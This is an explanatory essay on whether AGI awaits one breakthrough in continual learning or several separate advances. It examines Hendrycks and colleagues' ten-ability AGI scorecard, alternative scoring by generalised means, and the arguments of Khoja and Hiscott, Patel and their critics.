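# One Breakthrough in Continual Learning or Many Separate Gaps: What Remains on the Path to AGI

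## What the dispute is about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with the breadth of a human mind, rather than skill at a single job such as playing chess. Researchers and companies disagree about how far off it is, and part of the disagreement is about what is still missing. Some think today's language models lack one major ability, which is to keep learning once they are in use, and that ordinary engineering will solve the rest. Others think several things are missing and that no single advance will supply them all.

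Suppose a company uses an AI assistant to prepare its sales reports. On Monday, a manager notices that the assistant has started the financial year in January and explains that at this company it starts in April. The assistant corrects the report. On Friday, the manager asks for another report in a new conversation, and the assistant starts the year in January again. A human colleague given the same correction would get it right on Friday, and might also have checked last month's reports.

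### Training, release and the fixed weights

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strengths are numbers called weights, and they hold whatever the model retains from its training. Training starts with random weights and a very large collection of text, often with images and sound as well. The network predicts the next word of a passage, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real word and adjusts the weights slightly to make a better prediction more likely. This first stage, called pre-training, repeats that step over billions or trillions of examples. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote. In the second stage, post-training, developers adjust the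 same weights to prepare the model for use. They train it further on chosen examples, or they use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others.

Once the developer releases the model, ordinary use does not change its weights. Developers keep released models up to date without repeating pre-training by running further rounds of training and connecting the models to databases of recent facts. But the developer makes those updates, and the manager's remark on Monday does not change the weights.

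It is mathematically possible to train a model continuously while people use it. The obstacles are practical, and the most obvious is cost. *Memento-Skills* (2026), a paper on AI agents (models that act through software tools), attributes most agents' reliance on frozen models to the expense and complexity of continual updates.

 Put simply, keeping a model in permanent training costs more and is harder to manage than most operators will accept.

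Another obstacle is that changing a model's weights invalidates its earlier tests and approvals. By the time a company depends on a model, the model has a benchmark report, a review by testers who tried to make it misbehave, integration tests and sometimes an outside sign-off, all of which apply to one exact set of weights. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) considers this loss of certification a bigger drawback of learning after release than computing time.

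Catastrophic forgetting is the obstacle that researchers have worked on longest. Weight changes that improve performance on a new task can disturb the weights that older tasks rely on. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), cites experiments on models with 1 billion to 7 billion weights. Knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension all got worse as the models were trained on new instructions, and the larger models in that range lost more. Another team cited in the survey found that part of the loss was recoverable and the underlying knowledge was still there, so some of the damage may be less serious than it looks. Still, changing the weights to correct the financial year might damage something else that nobody thought to test.

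The assistant got Monday's second report right with the same weights as before, because a model's output depends on its context as well as its weights. The manager's correction was in the context window with the original request. The context window is the text, images and sound that a model can take into account at one time. Adapting in this way, with no change to the weights, is called in-context learning. It works even with large amounts of material. For example, a programmer can put an entire codebase into the window and the model will work with it. But Friday's conversation started with an empty window. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) calls this "amnesia".

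One option is to keep the whole week's conversation in the window, but Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Definition of AGI* that very long contexts take a lot of computation, can overload the mechanism by which a model picks out what is relevant, and do not scale to work that needs days or weeks of accumulated material. Another option, which takes less computation, is to save a note, "financial year starts in April", and have the software around the model put it into Friday's window. That software, called the harness, controls what the model sees, what it keeps between steps and which tools it can use. People talk past each other about whether a note in the harness counts as learning.

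### What people mean by continual learning

Continual learning means that an AI system learns from new experience after release and keeps what it learns without losing earlier abilities. Researchers used to ask only how a network could learn task B without forgetting task A. Hou and colleagues point out that this older work assumed that learning happens in a training stage and is stored in the weights. The term now also covers note files, libraries of saved skills and instructions that the system revises itself. It has at least three uses that are worth distinguishing.

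The most modest is remembering facts and preferences. The April rule is a fact that can be stored in a note. Hendrycks and colleagues call this ability "personalization adherence" and test whether a system applies rules, preferences and corrections consistently and unprompted over time. Doing so unprompted is the hard part, because when the manager asks for a sales report on Friday without mentioning the financial year, the system still has to retrieve the note.

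Acquiring skill from practice requires more than memory. After a dozen reports the human colleague works faster, knows which office sends its figures late, and checks the date boundaries in other documents too without being told to. According to the blog post *Continual Learning*, a system that stores experiences has memory, but it learns only when it generalises from them. Even so, there is good evidence that performance can improve with practice while a model's weights stay frozen. In *Learning on the Job*, The Memory Company (2026) gave two models an external store of written rules, distilled from the outcome of each task or from corrections. Agents with and without the store performed equally well at first, but only those with it improved, and they did so as the store filled. The result does not show how far such rules carry over to other kinds of work.

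The remaining use of the phrase is for updating the weights themselves. This is a mechanism, whereas remembering and improving are results, and either can occur without the other. A system could update its weights every night and still wrongly start the year in January, while another could correctly start it in April every time by reading a note. Khoja and Hiscott treat a dedicated long-term memory as essential, but say only that it would "perhaps" take the form of durable weight updates.

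*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) gives evidence that these distinctions matter. The paper tested eight methods on one small model, Qwen3-8B, giving it unrelated tasks one after another. A method that only rewrote the model's instructions gained almost 40% on financial questions, then lost nearly all of that gain when the tasks switched to biology. A method that trained the model's weights, using its own previous version as teacher, finished at or above its starting level on all three tasks. But methods of this kind struggled to replace outdated facts, which is what the manager needs. The paper concludes that continual learning "is not a single capability". If that holds for much larger models, continual learning could require two or three breakthroughs rather than one.

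### The two positions

Khoja and Hiscott sort advances into three sizes. Business-as-usual engineering is incremental work with known methods. A standard breakthrough is on the scale of the first reasoning models of 2024, which developers trained to write out intermediate steps before answering. A paradigm shift is larger, and their example is the pretrained Transformer, the network design behind most current language models. The one-breakthrough thesis is that a standard breakthrough in continual learning, plus business-as-usual engineering on everything else, would be enough for AGI.

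On the many-gaps view, several missing abilities each need separate work, and perhaps separate breakthroughs. Hendrycks and colleagues list abstract reasoning, intuitive physics, spatial memory and hallucination (confident false statements) as unsolved challenges alongside continual learning.

Both sides can accept that list. They disagree about how hard each gap is to close and whether closing one helps close the others. An assistant that never forgets the April rule may still misread the chart on page two. Someone could also think continual learning is the easy part. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" but puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. On that view, a breakthrough in continual learning could come soon and still leave most of the path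 to AGI ahead.

### Three definitions of AGI

How much is missing depends on how AGI is defined. Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that by some older definitions, AGI came several years ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates it to the first large language models, because people could ask them to do things outside their direct training. Three stricter definitions matter more here, and each makes a different gap the most important.

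OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, a weakness matters if it stops a system from doing paid work well without supervision. Because the definition says "most" work, a system can still qualify if its weaknesses affect only a few jobs. Workarounds are also acceptable. If a saved note fixes Friday's report, the employer has no reason to care whether the model's weights changed. Continual learning is therefore decisive only to the extent that jobs depend on knowledge that workers gain through experience and that notes can't capture.

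By this standard, OpenAI thinks it may already have reached AGI. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reports that the company presented its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as the likely start of AGI. But Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, who at the launch briefing called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, had restated the company's AGI mission that April without defining the term.

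The ARC Prize foundation runs ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles and games that people can solve without special knowledge. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI differently, as a system that can learn every skill people can learn, and do so just as efficiently. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* explains the emphasis on efficiency. It rejects the economic definition as a measure of intelligence because developers can make a system skilled at a known task with enough training data, which hides how badly the system copes with an unknown one. On ARC Prize's definition, the decisive gap is therefore how much experience a system needs before it can do something new. If the colleague grasps the April rule from one remark and the assistant needs forty corrected reports, the assistant falls short, even if it never makes the mistake again. On the foundation's newest games, GPT-6 Astra already needed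 fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, but games are a small part of the skills the definition covers.

The one-breakthrough thesis relies on Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists developed from a century of test results, and combine ten of them into an AGI Score from 0 to 100%. They exclude physical skills and specialised job knowledge. They also exclude profit, because the iPhone earns billions without being generally intelligent.

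Under this definition, a serious weakness in any basic human ability is enough to rule out AGI, whether or not an employer would pay to have it fixed. Workarounds get much less credit than they do under OpenAI's charter. Hendrycks and colleagues call them "capability contortions", and their main example is using a long context window in place of long-term memory. Friday's mistake therefore counts as a failure in itself, and they warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage would still be severely limited. The definition also requires vision, hearing and the other basic abilities, however well a system remembers.

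## A scorecard of ten abilities and where the points are missing

The one-breakthrough thesis began as an interpretation of the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published with their definition of AGI in October 2025. They gave GPT-5, an OpenAI model released that year, 57 points out of 100. The two camps disagree about the missing 43 points, so it matters which tests the model failed and how strict the marking was.

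### Ten abilities from human testing

Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory is named after three psychologists, Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It is based on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which test results rise and fall together. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but some tests are more strongly linked than others. If people who are good at repeating digits are usually also good at holding a list of words in mind, a psychologist may attribute both to one underlying ability. A century of such work produced a hierarchy of abilities. Dozens of narrow ones, such as scanning a picture for a target, are grouped into broad ones, such as visual processing, and a single general factor, known as *g*, sits above them all. Nearly all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals have moved towards this design since the late 1990s.

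Hendrycks and colleagues work at the level of the broad abilities and settled on ten. Three cover things people learn: mathematics, general knowledge, and reading and writing. Three concern memory: working memory, which holds information during a task, and the storage and retrieval of long-term memories. The others are vision, hearing, speed and on-the-spot reasoning. The fit with the theory is close but not exact. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), which traces the ten to their origins, matches on-the-spot reasoning directly to what psychologists call fluid reasoning, while speed covers two of the theory's broad abilities. Each of the ten carries 10 points, divided among narrower skills.

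### How testers award the points

The scorecard is a list of tasks, and anyone can score a model by trying the sample questions and judging whether it has each ability. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that two testers may reach different totals, and leave readers to judge whose scoring is reasonable. They prefer this to a fixed set of questions because a model can pass those without being able to do the task in general, as sometimes happens when its developer has trained it on very similar ones.

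For many tasks they still name a benchmark and a pass mark. To earn the 4 points for avoiding hallucination, a model must have a hallucination rate below 5% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without using a search tool. They usually treat a pass like this as necessary but not sufficient, and they advise testers to reword questions in case the model has memorised the answers. That advice matters for their own sample questions on long films such as *Star Wars* and *Avengers: Infinity War*, because a model that has read enough about those films might answer without watching them.

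The scorecard awards points in steps. For induction, which means discovering a rule from examples, testers use Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the solver works out what completes a grid of patterns. A model gets no points if it scores below the 50th percentile of people, 1 point from the 50th and 2 from the 90th. Testers mark picture puzzles separately from puzzles described in words. Some other steps are steeper. For visual reasoning, a model gets either 2 points or none, and it must score above 80% on each of five benchmarks, which include mental rotation, chart reading and telling the time from a clock face. A model that scores 79% on all five gets zero, the same as a model that cannot see, so some zeros on the scorecard may be near misses.

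The zero for long-term memory storage follows almost directly from the test's rules. The tester presents something new, such as a 3,000-word story, a made-up cipher or a phone number, and asks about it after the model has had another 48 hours' or a week's worth of experience. One sample task is to format a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week. The tester must ask in a new session with external tools switched off, so a model with fixed weights and an empty context window has nowhere to keep the information.

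A total of 100 is also a higher standard than the well-educated adult in the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that it represents someone highly proficient in every tested area, which is much more than having a college degree. Few graduates are both at the 90th percentile on Raven's matrices and good at judging rhythm. The paper scores two models and no people, so it gives no figure for a typical graduate.

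### The profiles of GPT-4 and GPT-5

The two models are GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025. The table gives their scores as of October 2025, with the largest gaps first.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Missing from GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost the points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 10 | All of it |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 7 | All but reading, writing and simple arithmetic |
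| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 6 | Images and video 3, sound 2, combined senses 1 |
| Long-term memory retrieval (recall) | 4 | 4 | 6 | Hallucination 4, fluency 2 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 | 6 | Perception 2, visual reasoning 2, generation 1, scanning 1 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 | 4 | Speech sounds 1, voice 1, rhythm 1, musical judgement 1 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 3 | Induction 2, adapting to a changed rule 1 |
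| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 | Culture 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 0 | None |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 0 | None |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **43** | |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Ten of those points came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero because it could not take in or produce images or sound. Another 7 came from reasoning and 6 from mathematics. Scores for storage, recall and speed did not change between 2023 and 2025, and those three abilities account for more than half of the points GPT-5 still lacked.

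OpenAI has released stronger models since then, but there is no newer official total. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still listed only GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the 2025 figures in November. The closest thing to an independent update is AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which compared GPT-6 Astra that September with tests of general intelligence researchers had proposed over the decades. It concluded that no test is generally accepted and that nobody had evaluated Astra directly on some of the proposed dimensions.

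The results it does list are hard to convert into AGI points. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, but this earns it no points beyond GPT-5's, because GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics and the scale stops at the level of a very capable person. Progress since 2025 can only show up in the eight abilities where GPT-5 lost points, and benchmark results in those areas cannot be turned into a new total until somebody goes through the scorecard's tasks.

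### What the missing 43 points consist of

Storage is the largest gap, but it accounts for only 10 of the 43 missing points. If GPT-5 had gained a perfect long-term memory in 2025 and nothing else had changed, its total would have been 67%. If its developers had instead fixed everything except storage, the total would have been 90%. Taken at face value, this counts against the one-breakthrough thesis, because the breakthrough would supply less than a quarter of what is missing. But points measure how much of the scorecard a model fails, not how hard the failures are to fix. The other 33 points might need a year of routine work or several new ideas.

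Even 67% probably overstates what an advance in memory alone would achieve, because several storage tests also depend on sight or hearing. The model has to name people from faces and voices presented two days earlier, remember the gist of a film, and redraw a diagram. Such tests make up as many as 4 of the 10 points. A model that cannot follow a film will have little of it to remember, however good its memory.

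At least 23 of the other 33 missing points are in sub-scores that involve images, sound or speed: 6 for vision, 4 for hearing, 7 for speed and 6 for working memory. GPT-5 lost working memory points only when the material was visual, audible or a mixture, and had full marks for text.

Two more points very likely belong with these. Recall includes six kinds of fluency, each worth 1 point. Four of them need only words, such as listing uses for a pencil. The other two are naming the objects in a slideshow at speed and sketching as many designs as possible. GPT-5 scored 4 out of 6, and the paper does not say which two it failed. GPT-4 got the same score, and it could neither process images nor draw. The simplest explanation is that both models earned the four verbal points and missed the other two. Adding those two brings the count to 25.

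The number of missing points that involve images, sound or speed could be a little higher. Half of the induction points are for picture puzzles, and the popular culture questions include recognising a face and a tune. If GPT-5 lost its 2 induction points and 1 culture point there, the number would be 28 of the 33. That would leave 4 points for hallucination and 1 for adaptation, which testers measure with a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning.

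The number of rows with gaps is therefore a poor guide to how many breakthroughs are still needed. Eight rows have gaps, and all of them except hearing include tests that use images, so better vision could raise several scores at once. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the abilities depend on one another, and that understanding a film takes hearing, vision and working memory. But reading a clock face, keeping track of where the fridge is and moving a mouse quickly may turn out to be three different engineering problems, even though all three involve images.

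### Capability contortions

Despite the zero for storage, an assistant used at work can seem to remember a project for weeks. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute this to capability contortions, workarounds in which a strength in one area covers for a severe weakness in another. Anyone who mistakes these workarounds for the missing abilities will misjudge how close AGI is. One example is the use of long context windows in place of memory. Another is the use of search in place of recall. In retrieval-augmented generation, software fetches relevant documents and puts them in the context window of a model that might otherwise invent facts. This improves the answers, but in their view the model still cannot reliably retrieve what it learned in training, and it still has no private store of experience that grows as people use it.

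The post *a bad definition of agi*, on the discussion forum LessWrong, objects that this confuses the claim that some AGIs would score 100% on the test with the claim that all of them would. It rejects the second claim mainly because of contortions, since a system might be general partly because it is good at getting round its weaknesses. The post also finds GPT-5's zero for storage unsurprising, given that the rules don't allow external tools.

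The objection has some force, and the rules are not quite consistent. Testers leave search on for questions about current affairs, so a model can earn the point by looking up who the president is. It may not look up a note about what its user said last week, because the scorecard's rules don't count even a good set of notes as memory. Still, the comparison with a person who writes things down only goes so far. Plenty of intelligent people depend on a diary, but someone who needed one for everything that happened before this morning would have a serious impairment, which is what "amnesia" means in the paper.

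### What happens when one ability is zero

The paper warns about a system that scores 90% overall but zero on storage. GPT-5 would fit that description if all its other gaps were closed. The paper compares a mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest parts, and recommends publishing the whole profile alongside the total. But the total is a plain average, so a strong ability makes up for a missing one.

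Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a different way to combine the same ten scores. It uses a family of averages called generalised means. Write the scores as s₁ to s₁₀, each as a percentage of full marks, and choose a number p:

M(p) = [ (s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10 ]^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more and high scores compensate for them less. At p = −1 the result is the harmonic mean, and it approaches the lowest of the ten scores as p goes to minus infinity. At p = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, replaces it.

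The bottleneck argument is easy to check by hand using the geometric mean. GPT-5's scores, as fractions of full marks, are 0.9, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. The zero is for storage, and it makes the mean zero. If storage were solved and scored 1, the product of the ten scores would be about 0.00726, and its tenth root, the mean, would be 0.61. With storage still at zero, the mean would be zero even if the other nine scores were perfect.

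Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth, so that a single zero doesn't make the whole geometric mean zero, and describes this floor as a minimal detectable competence. His table gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, although his text describes the result as near zero. He used a slightly earlier version of the profile, which totalled 58%. The published profile totals 57% and gives a geometric mean of 15%. The next table shows four cases calculated from the published profile.

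| Profile | Ordinary average | Geometric mean, zeros kept | Geometric mean with Fourati's floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 as scored in 2025 | 57% | 0% | 15% |
| One point of storage added | 58% | 49% | 49% |
| Storage solved, nothing else | 67% | 61% | 61% |
| Everything solved except storage | 90% | 0% | 25% |

The bottom right figure depends entirely on the choice of floor. With a floor of one thousandth, it would be 50%. Neither floor is obviously better, so the 25% is not evidence that such a system is a quarter of the way to AGI.

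The second row shows a more serious problem. A model could earn one storage point by reproducing short texts, such as a phone number or a limerick, after two days. That would raise its geometric mean from 0 to 49%, while the other nine storage points together would add only 12 percentage points. Hardly anyone would accept that this one skill takes a system halfway to general intelligence. The geometric mean makes it clear when an ability is missing altogether, but it exaggerates the value of the first small step. For the dispute about breakthroughs, this scoring implies that progress on storage is indispensable, but that GPT-5 would still reach only 61% with perfect storage.

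Fourati prefers a less extreme figure. He averages M(p) over every value of p from −1 to 1, which gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. In support, he notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of ARC Prize puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak support, since percentages on unrelated scales can be close by chance. When he applied the same method to 17 ordinary benchmarks, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 67%. None of those benchmarks tested memory over days, and Gemini 3 Pro didn't score zero on any of them. Fourati acknowledges that a combined score can reflect only the abilities it tests.

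### Equal weights and human categories

Hendrycks and colleagues gave each ability 10 points because they do not know which abilities matter most in a machine. In people, on-the-spot reasoning predicts performance on other mental tests well, but they doubt that this has to hold for AI. They allow that other weightings could be reasonable, and the choice changes the total considerably. If storage counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44%. If speed were left out and the remaining nine abilities had equal weights, it would score 60%. The weights within each ability matter too. Speech recognition carries 4 of the 10 points for hearing, and GPT-5 had all 4. Fourati calculates that if the five hearing skills counted equally, GPT-5's hearing score would drop from 60% of full marks to 33%.

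The century of evidence behind Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory is about people, so it does not settle these choices. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a study of competing definitions of AGI, separates the theory, which originated independently, from the later decisions about how to adapt the tests to machines, how to weight them and what counts as a pass. A critic can therefore accept the theory and still question every number in the profile.

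Evidence that the human categories fit AI is limited. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) finds that a study by Ilić and Gignac, which covered 591 language models and 12 tests, does not establish the theory's division of abilities in machines. It also cites work that ranked language models by their answers to human psychological questionnaires. The ranking did not match how the models behaved on related tasks, and for sexism and racism, models that scored higher on the questionnaires tended to score lower on the tasks. Those questionnaires measure attitudes, which a model may misreport more easily than the ability to find a path through a maze. Even so, a test that works on people can mislead when given to a language model.

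*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Reddy, 2025) goes further and calls the whole approach a category error. Human tests are based on the assumption that a mind holds only a few items at once and forgets gradually, whereas a language model can draw on its entire context window in parallel. Reddy's experimental figures contradict one another, so they can't support the argument. The argument is still a reason not to treat the ten abilities as the natural parts of an artificial mind, or to assume that a high score in one predicts anything about the rest. It is a much weaker objection to using the scorecard as a checklist, because we can test whether a person or a language model can repeat a phone number after two days, whatever goes on inside them.

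Snyder, Goodman and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind offer an alternative to Hendrycks and colleagues' list. They divide general intelligence into ten faculties of their own, drawing on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. Burnell and Kelly (2026) introduced that framework in March 2026 in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, along with a public competition to build the tests for it.

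## The claim that one breakthrough and ordinary engineering would suffice

Khoja helped write *A Definition of AGI*, and in the month it came out he and Hiscott used its scores to argue that AGI was closer than many people thought. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had just told an interviewer that it was about a decade away. Khoja and Hiscott judged how large an advance was needed in each of the seven abilities where GPT-5 had lost many points. They expected business-as-usual engineering to be enough for six of them. They thought only long-term memory storage, which they equate with continual learning, would need a breakthrough, and that a standard one would probably be enough.

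### The verdict on each gap

The table gives their verdicts and the main reason for each. It splits vision in two because their reasons for the two parts are very different.

| Gap | Advance they expect to be enough | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Visual reasoning | Business as usual | New models score much higher than old ones |
| World modelling (a sense of how physical things behave) | Business as usual | General progress tends to help everywhere |
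| On-the-spot reasoning | Business as usual | Models solve the same puzzles better in words than in pictures, so the fault is probably in seeing |
| Hearing | Business as usual | A startup's voice models beat those of the largest companies |
| Speed | Business as usual | Models of a given quality get faster and cheaper every year |
| Working memory for images and sound | Business as usual | Working memory for text already matches that of people |
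| Recall (hallucination) | Business as usual | One company's models hallucinate far less than another's |
| Long-term memory storage | Standard breakthrough | Leading companies are working on it and have promising ideas |

The reasons are strongest for hearing and hallucination, because in both cases another company had already done much better than OpenAI, which suggests that known methods can close most of the gap. Sesame AI, a startup that makes voice companions, had much better voice models than the big laboratories, and Khoja and Hiscott infer that the big laboratories had given sound a low priority. Anthropic's Claude models hallucinated much less often than GPT-5, though still somewhat more than people do.

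The claim is weakest for world modelling. In 2025 the best models did only slightly better than guessing at judging whether the events in a video were physically possible, so there was no rising trend to extend. Khoja and Hiscott acknowledge that researchers such as Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, think this ability may take more fundamental advances. They reply that general progress is "a tide that lifts many boats" and that a big improvement from ordinary engineering would not surprise them, but that does not show such an improvement is likely.

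Khoja and Hiscott's evidence on storage is mostly that companies are working on it. They quote Sam Altman of OpenAI on how much users want memory, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who suggested that a model might update its weights while it works through its context and said there were "lots of ideas that are very close to the ideas we have now". Both men have products to sell, and effort is a poor guide to how large a breakthrough is needed, since researchers have been working on catastrophic forgetting for decades. Khoja and Hiscott themselves call storage the most uncertain of the gaps, yet they conclude without qualification: "We are a standard breakthrough and business-as-usual research away from AGI."

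### What has to be true

That sentence depends on four premises, which are easier to test separately:

- The list of gaps is complete.
- Known methods will close every gap except storage.
- Storage needs a standard breakthrough and no paradigm shift.
- A system that has all the abilities will be able to use them together.

Whether the list is complete depends on the definition of AGI. Khoja and Hiscott count a publicly released model as AGI once its AGI Score passes 95%. The premise is then true by definition, because the score covers only the ten abilities on the list, but the conclusion is only about a score. When AI could run a sales department is a broader question, because the job may require things the score doesn't measure. A model could also pass with 96% while losing all 4 points for hallucination, though few managers would let a model that invents figures prepare a sales report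 unsupervised.

The last premise gets the least attention. Khoja and Hiscott repeat the comparison with an engine, but they don't explain why parts that pass separate tests should work well together. Some of the tests do combine abilities, such as the one that involves following a film. But a worker also has to notice which ability a problem requires without being told. For example, the sales assistant failed to apply the April rule on Friday because nobody mentioned it.

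### From "each is likely" to "all are likely"

Even if each premise about a single gap is likely to be true, the thesis requires all of them to be true, which is less likely. Khoja and Hiscott give no probabilities for the individual gaps, so the figures here are only an illustration. Suppose each of the six easier gaps has a 95% chance of being solved by business-as-usual engineering, and continual learning has a 70% chance of being solved by a standard breakthrough.

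If the seven outcomes are independent, like seven separate coin tosses, the chances multiply:

0.95⁶ × 0.70 ≈ 0.735 × 0.70 ≈ 0.51

So the thesis has about a 51% chance of being right, even though each part of it looks likely on its own. At the other extreme, the other six gaps might close whenever the hardest one does. Then the chance of closing all seven is 70%, the same as for the hardest one.

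The assumed 95% matters as much as whether independence holds, as the next table shows. The chance for continual learning stays at 70% throughout.

| Chance for each of the six easier gaps | All seven, if independent | All seven, if they rise and fall together |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 66% | 70% |
| 95% | 51% | 70% |
| 90% | 37% | 70% |
| 80% | 18% | 70% |

The gaps are certainly not fully independent. The same companies work on all of them with the same chips and money, and usually in the same model. Better vision alone would help with picture puzzles, visual working memory and computer use. The scores also suggest a connection, since seven of the ten abilities improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

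The scores for the other three, storage, recall and speed, did not change at all, which suggests a middle case. If vision, hearing, working memory and reasoning rise and fall together, while speed, recall and storage each vary independently, the chance is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.70, or about 60%. If all six easier gaps form one group and only storage is separate, it is 0.95 × 0.70, or about 67%. The second case may be nearer the truth, because the flat scores for speed and recall partly reflect the scorecard's coarse steps. Models got faster between 2023 and 2025, and Anthropic's got better at avoiding false statements. But under the tester's current rules, a model with fixed weights scores zero on storage however good it is at everything else.

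Two models are thin evidence for any pattern. The single percentage also doesn't show how many gaps would remain if the thesis failed. If the six easier gaps were independent at 95% each, there would be a 74% chance that known methods close all of them, a 23% chance that they leave exactly one open, and a 3% chance that they leave two or more open. If the thesis failed, it would usually be because one extra breakthrough was needed. If the gaps depend on one another, they are more likely to close together but also more likely to stay open together. For example, if training on video taught models much less about the physical world than training on text taught them about language, progress on vision, visual working memory and picture puzzles would stall for the same reason, and the verdicts on all three would be wrong.

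### The case that learning on the job is the main bottleneck

Four months before Khoja and Hiscott's article, Dwarkesh Patel had identified the same obstacle after trying to use language models for his own work. Patel interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), and in an essay on its site that June he described spending more than a hundred hours building tools for the show that used the models to tidy up automatic transcripts, pick out clips to post online and help him write essays. He rated the models five out of ten, although these were short tasks with text as both input and output, where they should have been at their best.

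Five out of ten would be a respectable start for a new employee, but Patel complained that the models stayed at that level. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things, thinking about what the audience liked and adjusting how they worked. With a model he could only rewrite the instructions, which helped far less. He therefore kept paying a person to do the transcripts, although a model could technically do them.

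Patel compares instructing a model with fixed weights to teaching the saxophone. A child learns by blowing into the instrument, listening to the sound and adjusting. In his analogy, each student instead gets only one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes detailed notes on what went wrong. The next student reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker. When that student fails, the teacher improves the notes. Patel argues that no notes, however good, would produce a saxophonist, and that notes are all a user can give such a model.

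The analogy fits some skills better than others. Much of what a saxophonist knows is physical and can't be written down. Patel's preferences as an editor may be easier to pass on, as his own experience suggests. When he wrote an essay with a model passage by passage, its first few suggestions were bad, and he replaced them with his own paragraphs. After about four paragraphs, the model began to make good suggestions. It had learned his style from these examples without any change to its weights, but it lost this when the session ended.

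In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggested that if a few paragraphs are enough to show a model what Patel wants, he could save a collection of them and load it at the start of every session. Patel also complained that after Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, summarized a long session, it sometimes undid an improvement he had worked hard for because the summary left out the reason for it. Mowshowitz suggested recording the reason in a comment next to the code, as human programmers do, though he did not know whether this worked yet with Claude.

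Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a broader objection in a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay. He thought a little extra training would solve Patel's particular problems, but that no company had yet made this easy for users. He also thought people learn at work by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting, which is close to what reinforcement learning already does. In his view, models do this less well because they judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each attempt. Both are matters of degree and were improving. If Greenblatt is right, continual learning could arrive through steady improvement of known methods, without an identifiable breakthrough.

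Greenblatt also doubted that learning was the main bottleneck in most jobs. In software engineering, the agents of mid-2025 fell short of what a person could do in three hours, which leaves little time to learn on the job. He thought they fell short because they were poor agents or simply confused. Patel, the best-known advocate of continual learning as the bottleneck, named a second obstacle himself, which was using a computer to carry out long errands such as preparing a small firm's taxes. He thought this might take years to solve, partly because there is no large store of recorded computer use to train on, as there was of text.

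Patel's marks are one person's opinion of models from the first half of 2025, so they are weak evidence of how well current models edit a transcript. His argument about the structure of work has lasted better. He developed it in a second essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025). His evidence is that AI companies were paying for practice environments that taught models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. Patel argues that this training would soon be pointless if models were about to learn such things for themselves on the job, and that AGI was not imminent if they weren't.

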